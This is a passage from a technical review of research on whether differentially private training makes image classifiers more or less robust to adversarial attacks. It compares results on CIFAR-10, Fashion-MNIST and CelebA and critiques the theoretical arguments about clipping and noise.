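Among the private networks, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose slightly as ε went from 2 to 8, so those trained with less privacy and less noise were slightly more robust. The difference between the natural network and all three private ones was larger, which suggests that it comes from something the private runs share, such as clipping, rather than the amount of noise.

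Bu and Zhang's l-infinity PGD used steps of 0.1, far too large for a budget of 4/255, but this made little difference, since APGD gave nearly identical scores. All of the attacks use gradients, though, so a gradient-free attack, or one with a loss that doesn't depend on the size of the logits, would have been a useful further check.

A larger doubt is whether the attacks changed the images' pixels or the 4,096 features extracted from them. The scores are very high for a pretrained network that was not trained to resist attacks. In 2026, Xu and Chen measured a robust accuracy of just 3% at 4/255 for a private CIFAR-10 network trained end to end.

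### The same layer with other settings

Bu and Zhang also tested settings that Tramèr and Boneh had tuned for natural accuracy, with R = 0.1 and a learning rate of 4 for private training. They used a learning rate of 0.4 for natural training. With these settings, the natural network scores higher instead. Its accuracy at 4/255 is 15.99%, compared with 0.16% for the private network with ε = 2. The private network's accuracy on unmodified images is 92.87%, three points higher than with the robust settings, and its privacy guarantee is the same.

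An appendix repeats this test with slightly different results and adds a third set of networks, the most accurate from a simple grid search that Bu and Zhang ran themselves. The table compares robust accuracy, in percent, under PGD at 4/255.

| How the settings were chosen | Natural | Private, ε = 2 | Private, ε = 4 | Private, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For robustness at 2/255 | 53.56 | 68.85 | 70.21 | 71.08 |
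| For accuracy, by Tramèr and Boneh | 15.96 | 0.03 | 9.09 | 28.09 |
| For accuracy, in a new search | 12.00 | 1.61 | 5.27 | 4.29 |

When the settings favor accuracy, the natural network scores higher than the private ones in every comparison except one of the six, the network with ε = 8 in the second row. A private classifier trained in the usual way, by maximizing accuracy, would therefore probably be easier to fool in this test than a natural one. The results are more mixed under l2 attacks at 0.5. With Tramèr and Boneh's settings, the natural network scores 35.95%, and the private ones score 12.76%, 40.97% and 54.53% as ε rises from 2 to 8.

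Some of the l2 scores at larger budgets can't be right. The accuracy-tuned private network with ε = 2 scores 9.49% at a budget of 1.0 and again at 2.0. On 32 by 32 color images, an l2 ball of radius 2.0 contains every l-infinity perturbation of up to 4/255, and such perturbations reduced this network's accuracy to 0.16%. Its true robust accuracy at 2.0 is therefore at most 0.16%, and the l2 attack missed a successful perturbation on at least 9% of the test images. The robustness-tuned private network scores 4.82% at the same budget, so PGD ranks the accuracy-tuned network higher even though it is more fragile. The robustness-tuned networks' scores keep falling as the budget grows.

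### Adversarially trained networks for reference

Naturally trained networks are a weak baseline for robustness, so Bu and Zhang also include adversarially trained ones. One is a linear layer on the same SimCLRv2 features, trained without privacy, which has 93.42% natural accuracy and 83.07% robust accuracy at 4/255. Compared with the robustness-tuned natural layer, adversarial training gained about 30 points of robust accuracy and lost less than one point of natural accuracy, while private training with ε = 2 gained 15 points and lost more than four. For someone who wants robustness and doesn't need privacy, these results give no reason to choose DP-SGD.

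The other reference networks are ResNet-50s from MadryLab's library, adversarially trained in all their layers. The private layer with ε = 2 looks similar to the ResNet-50 trained at an l2 budget of 0.5. At a test budget of 0.5, the private layer scores 71.99% and the ResNet-50 scores 70.17%; at 1.0, they score 46.30% and 40.47%. Bu and Zhang call the private networks comparable to the adversarially trained ones. This holds for moderate l2 budgets, but at an l-infinity budget of 16/255 the private layer scores 1.20%, while a ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 scores 18.13%. The ResNet-50 figures also come from MadryLab, whose attacks may have been stronger or weaker than Bu and Zhang's.

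### The search over learning rate and clipping norm

To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Bu and Zhang replaced ordinary clipping with a version that gives every example's gradient a length of 1. They trained private layers with ε = 2 at nine learning rates and natural layers at nine others. The table shows natural accuracy, and robust accuracy at 2/255, in percent.

| Private rate | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Non-private rate | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
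|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/512 | 83.42 | 73.40 | 1/32 | 94.23 | 79.32 |
| 1/256 | 84.36 | 75.45 | 1/16 | 94.31 | 79.57 |
| 1/128 | 87.33 | 78.92 | 1/8 | 94.38 | 74.18 |
| 1/64 | 89.45 | 81.03 | 1/4 | 94.46 | 66.20 |
| 1/32 | 90.76 | 80.96 | 1/2 | 94.60 | 55.87 |
| 1/16 | 91.76 | 78.87 | 1 | 94.39 | 46.00 |
| 1/8 | 92.50 | 72.77 | 2 | 94.21 | 41.75 |
| 1/4 | 92.54 | 58.29 | 4 | 93.84 | 45.21 |
| 1/2 | 92.70 | 26.97 | 8 | 93.77 | 46.55 |

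In both kinds of training, robust accuracy peaks at a lower learning rate than natural accuracy does. Both layers are most accurate at 1/2, the highest rate tested, but the private layer is most robust at 1/64 and the natural layer at 1/16. The private layer leads by 1.5 points when each is trained at the rate that makes it most robust, but the natural layer leads by 29 points when both are trained at 1/2.

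Raising the private learning rate from 1/8 to 1/2 improves natural accuracy by only 0.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 46 points. Tuning the learning rate for natural accuracy alone would select 1/2.

The small rise in the natural layer's robust accuracy at the highest learning rates is probably not a real gain in robustness. High learning rates can produce large weights and logits, which weaken attacks that use the cross-entropy loss. Bu and Zhang report no attack that would test this explanation.

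The full search also varied the clipping norm R. In plots of accuracy against both settings, the best combinations lie along a diagonal, so a larger R needs a smaller learning rate. This follows from the DP-SGD update. If R is smaller than every example's gradient, clipping shortens each gradient to length R, and the change in the weights is

−η × (1/B) × (Σ R × g/‖g‖ + σR × z) = −ηR × (1/B) × (Σ g/‖g‖ + σ × z)

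where z is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The learning rate and the clipping norm appear only as the product ηR, so a learning rate of 4 with R = 0.1 trains the same network as 0.4 with R = 1. When some gradients are already shorter than R, the equivalence is only approximate.

The product explains an apparent disagreement about learning rates. Bu and Zhang write that private training usually works best with a learning rate about ten times higher than natural training does. Tramèr and Boneh found that the best rate was about ten times lower with noise than without it, but they clipped the gradients to the same norm in both cases. Bu and Zhang compare private training with training that doesn't clip, so the private run needs a high learning rate to make up for its smaller, clipped gradients.

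Bu and Zhang probably misprinted the settings for the robustness-tuned network with ε = 2. They list a learning rate of 4 and R = 0.0625, which gives ηR = 0.25. In the table of learning rates, 1/4 gives a robust accuracy of 58.29% at 2/255, far below the 81.05% reported for this network. The most accurate private network in their search also had ηR = 0.25, and its robust accuracy was just 1.61% at 4/255. For the matching l2 experiment, they list a learning rate of 0.0625 and R = 0.25, which gives ηR = 1/64, the most robust rate in the table. These settings are probably a better starting point for repeating the main experiment.

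The diagonal disappears with some other optimizers. RMSprop, for example, divides each update by a running root mean square of recent gradients. When R is small enough to clip every gradient, both the update and the number it is divided by are proportional to R, so R cancels:

η × (R × ĝ) / (R × rms(ĝ)) = η × ĝ / rms(ĝ)

Here ĝ is the noisy gradient computed with R = 1. Only the learning rate then needs careful tuning. Bu and Zhang's plots for Adam, a related optimizer, also show little sensitivity to R when R is small.

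Poor tuning could explain one of the clearest patterns in the earlier studies, that Boenisch and colleagues' custom private network became far easier to fool as R, and with it ηR, rose tenfold. It less clearly explains why the LeNet-like networks with R = 1 were also more fragile than natural ones. Those networks had all their layers trained on digits, and the best ηR for a linear layer on SimCLRv2 features may not be the best for them.

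### Fashion-MNIST, where a stronger attack widened the lead

On Fashion-MNIST, Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of a small convolutional network, without pretrained features. They copied the private settings from Tramèr and Boneh, who had chosen them for natural accuracy. For natural training, they used a tenth of the private learning rate. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Natural | Private, ε = 2 | Private, ε = 4 | Private, ε = 8 |
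|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 89.75 | 85.95 | 86.60 | 86.74 |
| l-infinity 2/255, PGD | 76.19 | 78.29 | 79.84 | 81.47 |
| l-infinity 4/255, PGD | 64.44 | 69.71 | 72.69 | 74.74 |
| l-infinity 4/255, APGD | 53.41 | 67.13 | 70.84 | 73.71 |
| l-infinity 8/255, PGD | 47.24 | 54.62 | 57.87 | 60.52 |
| l-infinity 16/255, PGD | 23.26 | 28.51 | 31.68 | 30.90 |
| l2 0.5, PGD | 25.21 | 46.09 | 54.30 | 59.23 |
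| l2 0.5, APGD | 23.13 | 45.41 | 53.92 | 58.98 |

All three private networks score higher than the natural one at every budget in the table except zero, even though nobody tuned them for robustness. At 4/255, the private network with ε = 2 leads by 5.3 points under PGD and by 13.7 under APGD. Switching from PGD to APGD, the stronger attack, lowers the natural network's score by 11 points and the private one's by less than 3, so PGD overestimated the natural network's robustness by much more.

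The opposite happened in the study by Boenisch and colleagues, where weak gradient attacks made some private networks look more robust than they were. Bu and Zhang don't list the PGD step size for Fashion-MNIST. If it was 0.1, as on CIFAR-10, it would have weakened PGD most on a network with a strongly curved loss. APGD with 20 steps may still be too weak, and an attack such as Square Attack could change the gap again in either direction.

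The l2 scores at larger budgets again look unreliable. The natural network's accuracy falls only from 7.87% to 7.47% when the budget doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, which suggests that the attack had stalled on the remaining images.

The Fashion-MNIST results are still the better evidence for Bu and Zhang's view. The private networks score higher under both norms and two attacks, and no frozen feature extractor complicates the test. The natural baseline is the weak point. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design without privacy and thought it had too little regularization (measures against overfitting), whereas their private networks all underfit the training data. A natural network that stopped training earlier might have been more robust, so a fair comparison would have to tune the natural network too.

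Private networks didn't score higher on every dataset. On MNIST under l-infinity attacks, the naturally trained network scored higher in nearly every comparison. On CelebA, the networks scored almost zero at 4/255 with or without private training.

### What Pareto optimality means here

Natural training gives higher natural accuracy, but private training sometimes gives higher robust accuracy. Bu and Zhang describe this trade-off by calling private networks Pareto optimal, meaning that no other network in the group being compared is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They prove a version of this claim for a simple linear classifier, then test it on CIFAR-10.

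Bu and Zhang plot robust accuracy at 4/255 against natural accuracy at successive points in training. They compare private and natural versions of two networks, a linear layer on SimCLRv2 features and a small network trained end to end. The private linear layer uses ε = 8. They observe that no natural point lies above and to the right of all the private points for the same kind of network, and conclude that a natural classifier may be more accurate or more robust than the private ones, but not both.

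That observation is too weak to prove the conclusion, which requires at least one private network that no natural network beats on both natural and robust accuracy. Suppose two private networks have natural and robust accuracies of (90%, 70%) and (92%, 60%), and two natural networks have (91%, 71%) and (93%, 61%). Neither natural network beats both private ones, so the observation holds. But each private network is beaten on both measures by one of the natural networks, so neither is Pareto optimal.

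In the table of learning rates, the private layers trained at 1/64 and 1/32 have a robust accuracy of about 81% at 2/255, which is higher than any natural layer's. The natural layer trained at 1/16 is better than the other seven private layers on both natural and robust accuracy. The full grid search also found a private layer with a robust accuracy of 80.20% and a natural accuracy of 91.27%. Its natural accuracy is still three points below that of the most robust natural layer (94.31%), although Bu and Zhang say that it closes the gap.

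At 2/255, the claim therefore depends on a difference of about 1.5 points in robust accuracy. The evidence is stronger at 4/255, where the private layers lead by at least 15 points, although a natural layer tuned at 4/255 might do better than the one tuned at 2/255.

Pareto optimality is also easy to achieve when scores are low. At 16/255, none of the robustness-tuned natural or private layers exceeds 1.20% accuracy. A classifier that always predicts "cat" would be Pareto optimal in that group because it gets 10%.

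Whether private networks score higher also depends on which networks they are compared with. Bu and Zhang write in their introduction that any model more accurate than the private ones must be less robust. Their own adversarially trained layer is a counterexample, since it beats all three robustness-tuned private layers on both natural accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255. Their results can support only the later version of the claim, which compares private networks with natural ones alone.

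## Why does one 4/255 test give 69% and another 3%?

Bu and Zhang's private CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 2 has a robust accuracy of 69% under an l-infinity budget of 4/255. In March 2026, Xu and Chen reported 3% at the same budget for a private CIFAR-10 network with ε = 3. The two classifiers have little in common besides the dataset and the budget:

| | Bu and Zhang | Xu and Chen |
|---|---|---|
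| Privacy budget ε | 2 | 3 |
| Pretraining | SimCLRv2, on ImageNet | None |
| Layers trained privately | The last one | All |
| Weights trained privately | About 41,000 | About 551,000 |
| Settings chosen for | Robustness at 2/255 | Not stated |
| Natural accuracy | 89.86% | 58% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 68.85% | 3% |
| Same network, trained naturally | 53.56% | Not reported |

The privacy budgets are too close to explain the gap, and the more private classifier is the more robust one. Natural accuracy also explains little of the gap. The attack makes Xu and Chen's network misclassify about 95% of the images it originally classified correctly. Even if the network had started at 89.86%, losing the same share would have left it below 5%.

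### The 2026 experiment

Xu and Chen used a small convolutional network that Tramèr and Boneh had tested earlier, with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They trained it from scratch using DP-SGD with a clipping norm of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, and tried several learning rates. For MNIST, they trained a LeNet. They attacked with PGD at 4/255, but don't give the step size or number of steps. The scores are averages over three training runs.

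Xu and Chen designed the experiment to test the theory that a private network does worse when the useful features in its images are small compared with the privacy noise. To make the features smaller, they padded each image with its background color and then shrank it to the original size, so the object took up less of the image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Padding ratio | 0% | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
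|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unmodified | 97 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 86 |
| MNIST, attacked | 95 | 89 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, unmodified | 58 | 54 | 51 | 48 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The MNIST rows show how much a score at 4/255 depends on the images. At a padding ratio of 75%, the network still classifies 86% of the digits correctly, but its robust accuracy falls from 95% to 1% under the same attack budget and privacy budget. Padding MNIST also lowers the robust accuracy of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 78% to 20%, while its natural accuracy falls only from 93% to 91%.

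These results fit the theory, but they don't show that privacy noise caused the losses. A smaller digit leaves fewer pixels to tell a 3 from an 8, while the attacker can still change all 784. A naturally trained network would face the same problem, but Xu and Chen didn't run the padding test on one.

The missing baseline matters even more for the 3%. Tramèr and Boneh found that a CIFAR-10 network of this design reaches 80% natural accuracy without privacy, but they didn't attack it. At 3%, the private version would be slightly more robust if the non-private network's robust accuracy at 4/255 were 0%, as is common for naturally trained networks, but much less robust if it were 20%.

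Two of Xu and Chen's other experiments come closer to isolating a cause. In one, they varied the privacy noise on synthetic data with four groups whose features differed in size, and attacked a two-layer network with a budget of 0.02. More noise raised the loss under attack for only some of the groups. In the other, they trained private MNIST networks with fewer examples of the digit 5. Accuracy on 5s was 97% with or without the attack when there were 3,000 examples, but with 100 it was 71% without the attack and 60% with it.

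The two papers report similar results on ordinary MNIST. At 4/255, Bu and Zhang's private network with ε = 2 has a robust accuracy of 95.79%, compared with 95% for Xu and Chen's LeNet. This is weak evidence that neither group's attack code is badly broken, since attacks at 4/255 barely test an MNIST network.

### Tuning and pretraining

Tuning alone can produce a gap this large, since Bu and Zhang's own private layer with ε = 2 scored below 2% when its settings favored natural accuracy.

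Xu and Chen probably used settings that favored accuracy. In Tramèr and Boneh's search over batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths, private networks of this design with ε = 3 had natural accuracies from 39.4% to 59.2% and a median of 52.5%. Xu and Chen's 58% is near the top of that range. A lower learning rate might have given a less accurate but more robust network. Bu and Zhang also attacked a CIFAR-10 network of this design at 4/255, which would be the most direct comparison, but they show its scores only as points in a plot.

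Pretraining is the other obvious possible explanation for the gap. It clearly improves natural accuracy, and better features improve it more. Tramèr and Boneh's private linear layer reached 92.7% on SimCLRv2 features but only 80.0% on features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, both with ε = 2.

Xu and Chen treated the CIFAR-10 training images as public, pretrained a ResNet-18 on them, and fine-tuned it privately on some of the test images. The network reached 91% natural accuracy, slightly more than Bu and Zhang's private classifier. Xu and Chen also measured how accuracy fell when they rotated the images used for fine-tuning and testing, but they report no attack on this network, so their results don't show whether pretraining also helps adversarial robustness.

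### Pretrained networks on CelebA

Bu and Zhang did attack pretrained networks in their CelebA experiment. They took a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet, and trained all the layers to tell whether a face is smiling. The private versions were trained for five epochs with DP-RMSprop, a private form of the RMSprop optimizer. The attack was 20 steps of l-infinity PGD with a step size of 1/255. The table shows accuracy in percent.

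| Network and budget | Private, ε = 2 | Private, ε = 4 | Private, ε = 8 | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, unmodified | 80.10 | 85.10 | 88.48 | 91.91 |
| ResNet18, 2/255 | 1.26 | 0.47 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| ResNet18, 4/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ViT, unmodified | 92.30 | 92.33 | 92.09 | 92.87 |
| ViT, 2/255 | 1.42 | 2.02 | 10.35 | 0.08 |
| ViT, 4/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Random guessing would get about half of these images right, so a score of 1% means the attacker controls nearly every answer. The private transformers were pretrained and had natural accuracies of about 92%, yet none withstood the attack at 4/255, so pretraining and high natural accuracy alone can't explain the 69% on CIFAR-10.

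Bu and Zhang point out that the CelebA networks, whose layers were all trained, are much more vulnerable than the linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. But it is not obvious why training only the last layer should protect a network, since an attack on the pixels passes through the earlier layers whether or not they are frozen. For CIFAR-10, those layers are SimCLRv2, which had no adversarial training. If a small change to the pixels can change SimCLRv2's features a lot, a linear layer on top can do little to compensate.

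CelebA is an imperfect guide to CIFAR-10. The resized faces have 150,528 values each, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and higher resolution tends to make attacks easier. Bu and Zhang also didn't search carefully for the most robust settings on CelebA. Still, the contrast raises the question of whether the CIFAR-10 attack changed any pixels.

### Pixels or features?

The doubt arises because Tramèr and Boneh's released code trains the linear layer separately from SimCLRv2. One program passes each CIFAR-10 image through SimCLRv2 and saves its 4,096 features to disk. A second program loads these features and trains the linear layer on them with DP-SGD. An attack added to the second program would change the features instead of the images, unless someone first reconnected the layer to SimCLRv2.

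Bu and Zhang follow this setup. They define the perturbation as something added to the input x, which could mean either pixels or features, because a linear layer trained on saved features takes a list of 4,096 features as its input. Their wording suggests pixels, since they write in a footnote that attacks act on the sample while clipping acts on the gradient. So does their comparison with MadryLab's networks, whose scores come from attacks on pixels. They name a public codebase for the CelebA experiment but none for CIFAR-10.

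The scores suggest that the attack perturbed features rather than pixels. At an l2 budget of 0.25, the robustness-tuned natural layer has a robust accuracy of 82.91%, while MadryLab's naturally trained ResNet-50 has 8.66%. The adversarially trained layer's score is even harder to explain if the attack perturbed pixels. That layer was trained at 2/255 and has a robust accuracy of 66.99% at 8/255, while MadryLab's ResNet-50, with all its layers adversarially trained at 8/255, has 53.49%. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had 59.53%, though under a stronger attack. Adversarial training of a last layer can change how much it relies on each feature, but not how far an attacker can move those features by altering the pixels. It would be surprising if this were enough to beat networks trained for robustness in every layer.

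SimCLRv2 might be unusually robust for a network without adversarial training. As *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models* explains, SimCLR trains the network to give similar features to an image and to altered copies of it, such as rotated ones. This could help a little, but the alterations aren't chosen to fool the network, and resisting them doesn't imply resisting gradient-based attacks.

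### Why the attacks agree so closely

The agreement between different attacks also suggests that features explain the gap. Bu and Zhang attacked the robustness-tuned layers with FGSM, PGD, APGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start. For the private layer with ε = 2, PGD, APGD and BIM gave identical scores, and FGSM came within a point of them.

PGD and APGD give similar results for more than this one classifier. The CIFAR-10 results cover twelve linear layers, some trained privately and some naturally, with three ways of choosing the settings. The largest difference between PGD and APGD at 4/255 is 0.08 percentage points, or eight images out of 10,000. The difference was 11 points for the naturally trained Fashion-MNIST network, which takes pixels as its input.

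A linear function would produce this kind of agreement, even with an oversized step. Bu and Zhang's PGD step size of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is more than six times the budget of 4/255, so the attack visits only corners of the permitted cube, which can weaken it on a curved loss. For a linear classifier with margins m_j, however, the cross-entropy loss is

loss(p) = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j(p))), summed over the rival classes

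Each margin is a linear function of the perturbation p, which makes the loss convex. A convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner, so an attack that visits only corners isn't missing anything better in between. It also can't lose ground. If g is the gradient at p, the next corner p′ is the point of the cube where g · p′ is largest, and convexity gives

loss(p′) ≥ loss(p) + g · (p′ − p) ≥ loss(p)

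Oversized steps are therefore harmless when the attack acts directly on the inputs of a linear layer, although the search can still settle on a corner that is not the best one. If the attack passed through all the layers of SimCLRv2, oversized steps could weaken it, and APGD's smaller steps should have fooled the classifier on at least some additional images.

The oversized step is an unlikely explanation for the 69% by itself, since APGD, which sets its own step size, gave the same score.

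FGSM is less helpful as evidence. It comes within a point of PGD for the three robustness-tuned private layers, but differs by 2.7 points for the natural one and by 21 to 26 points for some of the accuracy-tuned layers. Even a linear classifier can show gaps like these if it has more than two classes. Agreement between FGSM and PGD doesn't prove linearity either. On MNIST, they differ by about 0.1 points for networks trained end to end because 4/255 is such a small budget there.

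Other mistakes could have inflated the scores. For example, if the attack code applied the budget after rescaling the pixels to a wider range, the real change to each pixel would have been smaller than 4/255. That would explain the high scores, but it would not as easily explain why PGD and APGD give almost identical results on all twelve layers.

The published numbers make it more likely than not that the attack changed features, but Bu and Zhang's description doesn't settle the question.

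### What a feature budget would mean

A budget of 4/255 is four brightness levels for pixels, but it has no visual meaning for SimCLRv2's features, which Tramèr and Boneh didn't normalize. If someone multiplied all the features by ten and divided the layer's weights by ten, the classifier would label every photograph as before and be just as robust to changes in the pixels. But an attacker would need a feature budget ten times as large, so the robust accuracy at 4/255 would rise.

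If the attack did change features, the private layer's 15-point lead would still be a real difference between two linear classifiers on the same features, but it would be weak evidence of how easily someone could fool either one with an altered photograph. The comparisons with MadryLab's networks and between 69% and 3% would also be meaningless, because one budget would limit changes to features and the other would limit changes to pixels.

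### How to settle it

The easiest way to test whether Bu and Zhang attacked the features is to retrain the natural layer with the published settings (a learning rate of 1/16, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 1,024) and apply the formula for linear classifiers to the saved test features. The formula compares each margin with γ‖v_j‖₁ and gives the layer's exact robust accuracy under a feature attack, so this test needs no attack on the pixels. If the result is close to 53.56%, Bu and Zhang almost certainly attacked the features. If their attack code also clipped its inputs to the range from 0 to 1, as pixel attacks do, the formula would need the same limits.

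The second check is to attack the whole classifier:

1. Join SimCLRv2 and the trained layer into one network that takes a CIFAR-10 image and returns ten logits. Any resizing or rescaling of the pixels belongs inside this network.
2. Confirm that its natural accuracy is about 94% for the natural layer and 90% for the private one.
3. Run APGD at 4/255 on the original 32 by 32 pixels, with gradients passing back through all of SimCLRv2, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a margin loss.
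4. Run Square Attack on the images that survive, in case the gradients are misleading.
5. Save some of the altered images and check that no pixel has moved by more than four levels.

With 20 steps per image, one APGD run takes about 200,000 gradient computations per classifier, which is modest for a network of this size. The accuracy-tuned layers are worth including because their low scores may also have come from a feature attack.

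If the private layer still scores near 69%, SimCLRv2's features are far more robust than those of ordinary naturally trained networks, and such pretraining would deserve much more attention as a defense. If both layers fall close to zero, as the CelebA networks did, their order at 4/255 will mean little, and a useful comparison would need smaller budgets, perhaps 0.5/255 or 1/255. Bu and Zhang's best evidence that private training can improve robustness would then be the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

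## How do clipping and noise change robustness?

Bu and Zhang argue that the clipping in DP-SGD can make a classifier more robust, while Xu and Chen argue that the noise makes it less robust. Both could be right, since clipping and noise are different parts of the algorithm.

### Two classes of unequal spread

Bu and Zhang analyze a simple problem with two equally common classes. Each input has d coordinates. In the positive class, every coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation Ks, and in the negative class the mean is −θ and the standard deviation is s. K is greater than 1, so the positive class is more spread out and harder to classify. (The paper writes σ for s, but σ is the noise multiplier here.)

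The classifier sums the coordinates and predicts "positive" if the sum plus an intercept b is above zero. The weights are all fixed at 1, so training adjusts only b. Equal weights are best for these data, with or without an attack, because the coordinates are interchangeable.

An l-infinity attack with budget γ can move the sum by dγ. The attacked classes therefore behave as if their centers were at ±d(θ − γ) instead of ±dθ. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the robust error (100% minus the robust accuracy) is

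robust error = ½ Φ((b − d(θ − γ)) / (s√d)) + ½ Φ((−b − d(θ − γ)) / (Ks√d))

The first term counts mistakes on the negative class and the second counts mistakes on the positive class. The intercept with the lowest robust error is

b_γ = D(K² + 1)/(K² − 1) − K√(4D²/(K² − 1)² + ds²q)

where D = d(θ − γ) and q = 2 log K/(K² − 1). At γ = 0, this gives b₀, the intercept with the lowest natural error. As γ grows, b_γ falls, which moves the boundary away from the narrow negative class. A shift of a given size covers more standard deviations of a narrow class than of a wide one, so the narrow class needs more room when an attacker is present.

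### What clipping does to the boundary

The gradient for b is a single number. Positive examples push b up and negative ones push it down. Bu and Zhang argue that without clipping, the positive class pushes harder at b_γ, so b rises toward b₀. If the clipping norm R is smaller than every example's gradient, all examples push equally hard, so the two classes balance and b can stay at b_γ.

They prove two theorems about an intercept b_DP learned by private training:

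- Theorem 2: if b_DP is below b₀, there is some budget γ* > 0 at which the private classifier has the lowest robust error of all linear classifiers.
- Theorem 3: suppose that γ(K² + 1)/(2K) < |θ − γ| + |θ| and that b_DP lies between b_γ and b₀. Then the private classifier has a lower robust error at γ than the classifier with intercept b₀, and any intercept with a lower natural error than b_DP has a higher robust error.

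Theorem 3 formalizes their claim that private classifiers can be Pareto optimal. Both theorems also hold for l2 attacks with γ/√d in place of γ.

Theorem 2 holds because b_γ falls continuously and without bound from b₀ as γ grows, so it passes through every value below b₀, including b_DP. γ* is therefore just the budget at which b_γ matches the learned intercept, and that budget may not be relevant in practice.

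### How large is the effect?

Bu and Zhang illustrate the theory with K = 4, s = 0.2 and θ = 1, for which the condition in Theorem 3 holds at budgets below 0.64. In their plots, private training with ε = 15 ends up close to the best intercept for a budget of γ = 0.075. With two coordinates, the formulas give b₀ = 1.094 and b_γ = 0.997 at that budget. The table shows the resulting errors in percent.

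| l-infinity budget | Best natural intercept (1.094) | Private intercept (0.997) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.075 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 7.68 | 4.70 |

At a budget of 0.075, where the private classifier is the best possible, its robust error is only 0.06 points lower. At 0.3, it is about three points lower, although the best intercept for that budget would reduce the error to 1.92%. The theory shows that clipping can improve robustness in principle, but the effect in this example is much smaller than the 15-point lead in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

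The argument also leaves out the noise, which Bu and Zhang set to zero, reasoning that it adds variance to the gradient without changing its mean. If the theory is right, clipped training without noise would move the boundary in the same way. This benefit would then come from clipping rather than privacy, since training without noise gives no privacy guarantee.

A more serious gap is that balance between the classes doesn't pull the intercept toward b_γ. If R is small enough to clip every gradient, the pushes from two equally large classes cancel at every value of b, so the intercept could stay at b_γ but could equally stay wherever it started. With a larger R, some gradients remain unclipped, and where b settles depends on the number of unclipped gradients and on the loss.

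Bu and Zhang's argument depends on the loss, which they don't specify. With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the negative class in their example would contribute more than three times as much to the gradient as the positive class at b = 0.997, the opposite of what they describe. Even ordinary training, without clipping, would settle near b = 0.19, far below b₀. The theorems remain valid, but they compare the private classifier with the one that makes the fewest natural errors, which ordinary training may not find.

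A linear classifier's robustness depends on its margin relative to the size of its weights. Because the theory fixes the weights at 1 and they can't grow, it also can't describe what happens when noise accumulates in them.

### Noise in a two-layer network

Xu and Chen study a small two-layer convolutional network and train only its first layer. Each input has two patches of d numbers. One contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other random noise unrelated to the class. Each class has a common feature and a rare one.

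Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, ‖u‖₂/τ. Here ‖u‖₂ is the length of the feature, and τ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. In the notation of DP-SGD, τ = σR/B. Their upper bound on the natural test loss has three parts:

- an error that vanishes as training continues;
- an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples;
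- a privacy error that is inversely proportional to the feature-to-noise ratio.

The privacy error is also larger for features that appear in few training examples. In simulations that varied feature size and noise level, Xu and Chen found that noise barely affects accuracy up to a point, beyond which accuracy drops abruptly.

An attack adds a further term to the bound:

adversarial loss ≤ natural bound + O((TR/m + τ√(Td)/m + s₀√d) × γ × d^(1 − 1/p))

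T is the number of training steps, m is the number of filters per class, s₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights, and p specifies the norm that limits the attack. The last factor is √d for l2 attacks and d for l-infinity attacks. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor.

The middle term in the large parentheses comes from the privacy noise. If the noise level is the same at every step, this term grows with √T, because independent random draws partly cancel and the sum of T draws is typically only √T times as large as one draw. But keeping the privacy budget fixed over a longer run requires more noise per step. τ then grows roughly as √T, so the whole term grows roughly in proportion to T.

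Xu and Chen argue that this noise should help an attacker because it makes the network learn patterns unrelated to the class and increases the network's weights. A perturbation p changes the input to a neuron by w · p, where w is the neuron's weight vector, so the same perturbation can have a larger effect when the weights are larger.

### What an upper bound leaves open

This mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that private networks are less robust. As with robust accuracy, comparing two upper bounds doesn't show which network does better. Proving that private training is worse would require a lower bound on the private network's adversarial loss that exceeds an upper bound on the natural network's.

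Xu and Chen prove a lower bound only for the expected natural loss. The bound also applies to the adversarial loss, since an attack can't reduce the loss, but it doesn't measure how much an attack increases it. They give no corresponding bound for natural training. When τ is fixed, the TR term, which comes from the clipped gradients, grows faster with T than the noise term does, and gradients add up in natural training too.

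Xu and Chen's result also assumes that the batch is a fixed fraction of the dataset, the learning rate is small, the features are large compared with the noise in the data and the privacy noise, and the loss on every test example stays above some positive constant. The bound is on loss rather than accuracy, and a network can have a high cross-entropy loss because it is badly wrong on a few images.

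Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, make the connection to weight size more directly for logistic regression. An l-infinity attack can raise the logistic loss by at most γ‖w‖₁. Privacy noise tends to increase the size of w. Because the noise has a mean of zero and is independent of the gradient, one noisy step gives

expected ‖w‖₂² = ‖w‖₂² after the same step without noise + d(ητ)²

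Larger weights alone don't make a classifier easier to fool, so the noise reduces robustness only if it increases the weights without increasing the margins. Hayes and colleagues also attacked small convolutional networks with 100 steps of PGD. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the private network's robustness curve looked like a shifted copy of the natural network's.

### When noise improves accuracy

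Noisy gradient descent can also give a lower natural test error than ordinary gradient descent. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar two-layer network and identifies conditions under which this happens.

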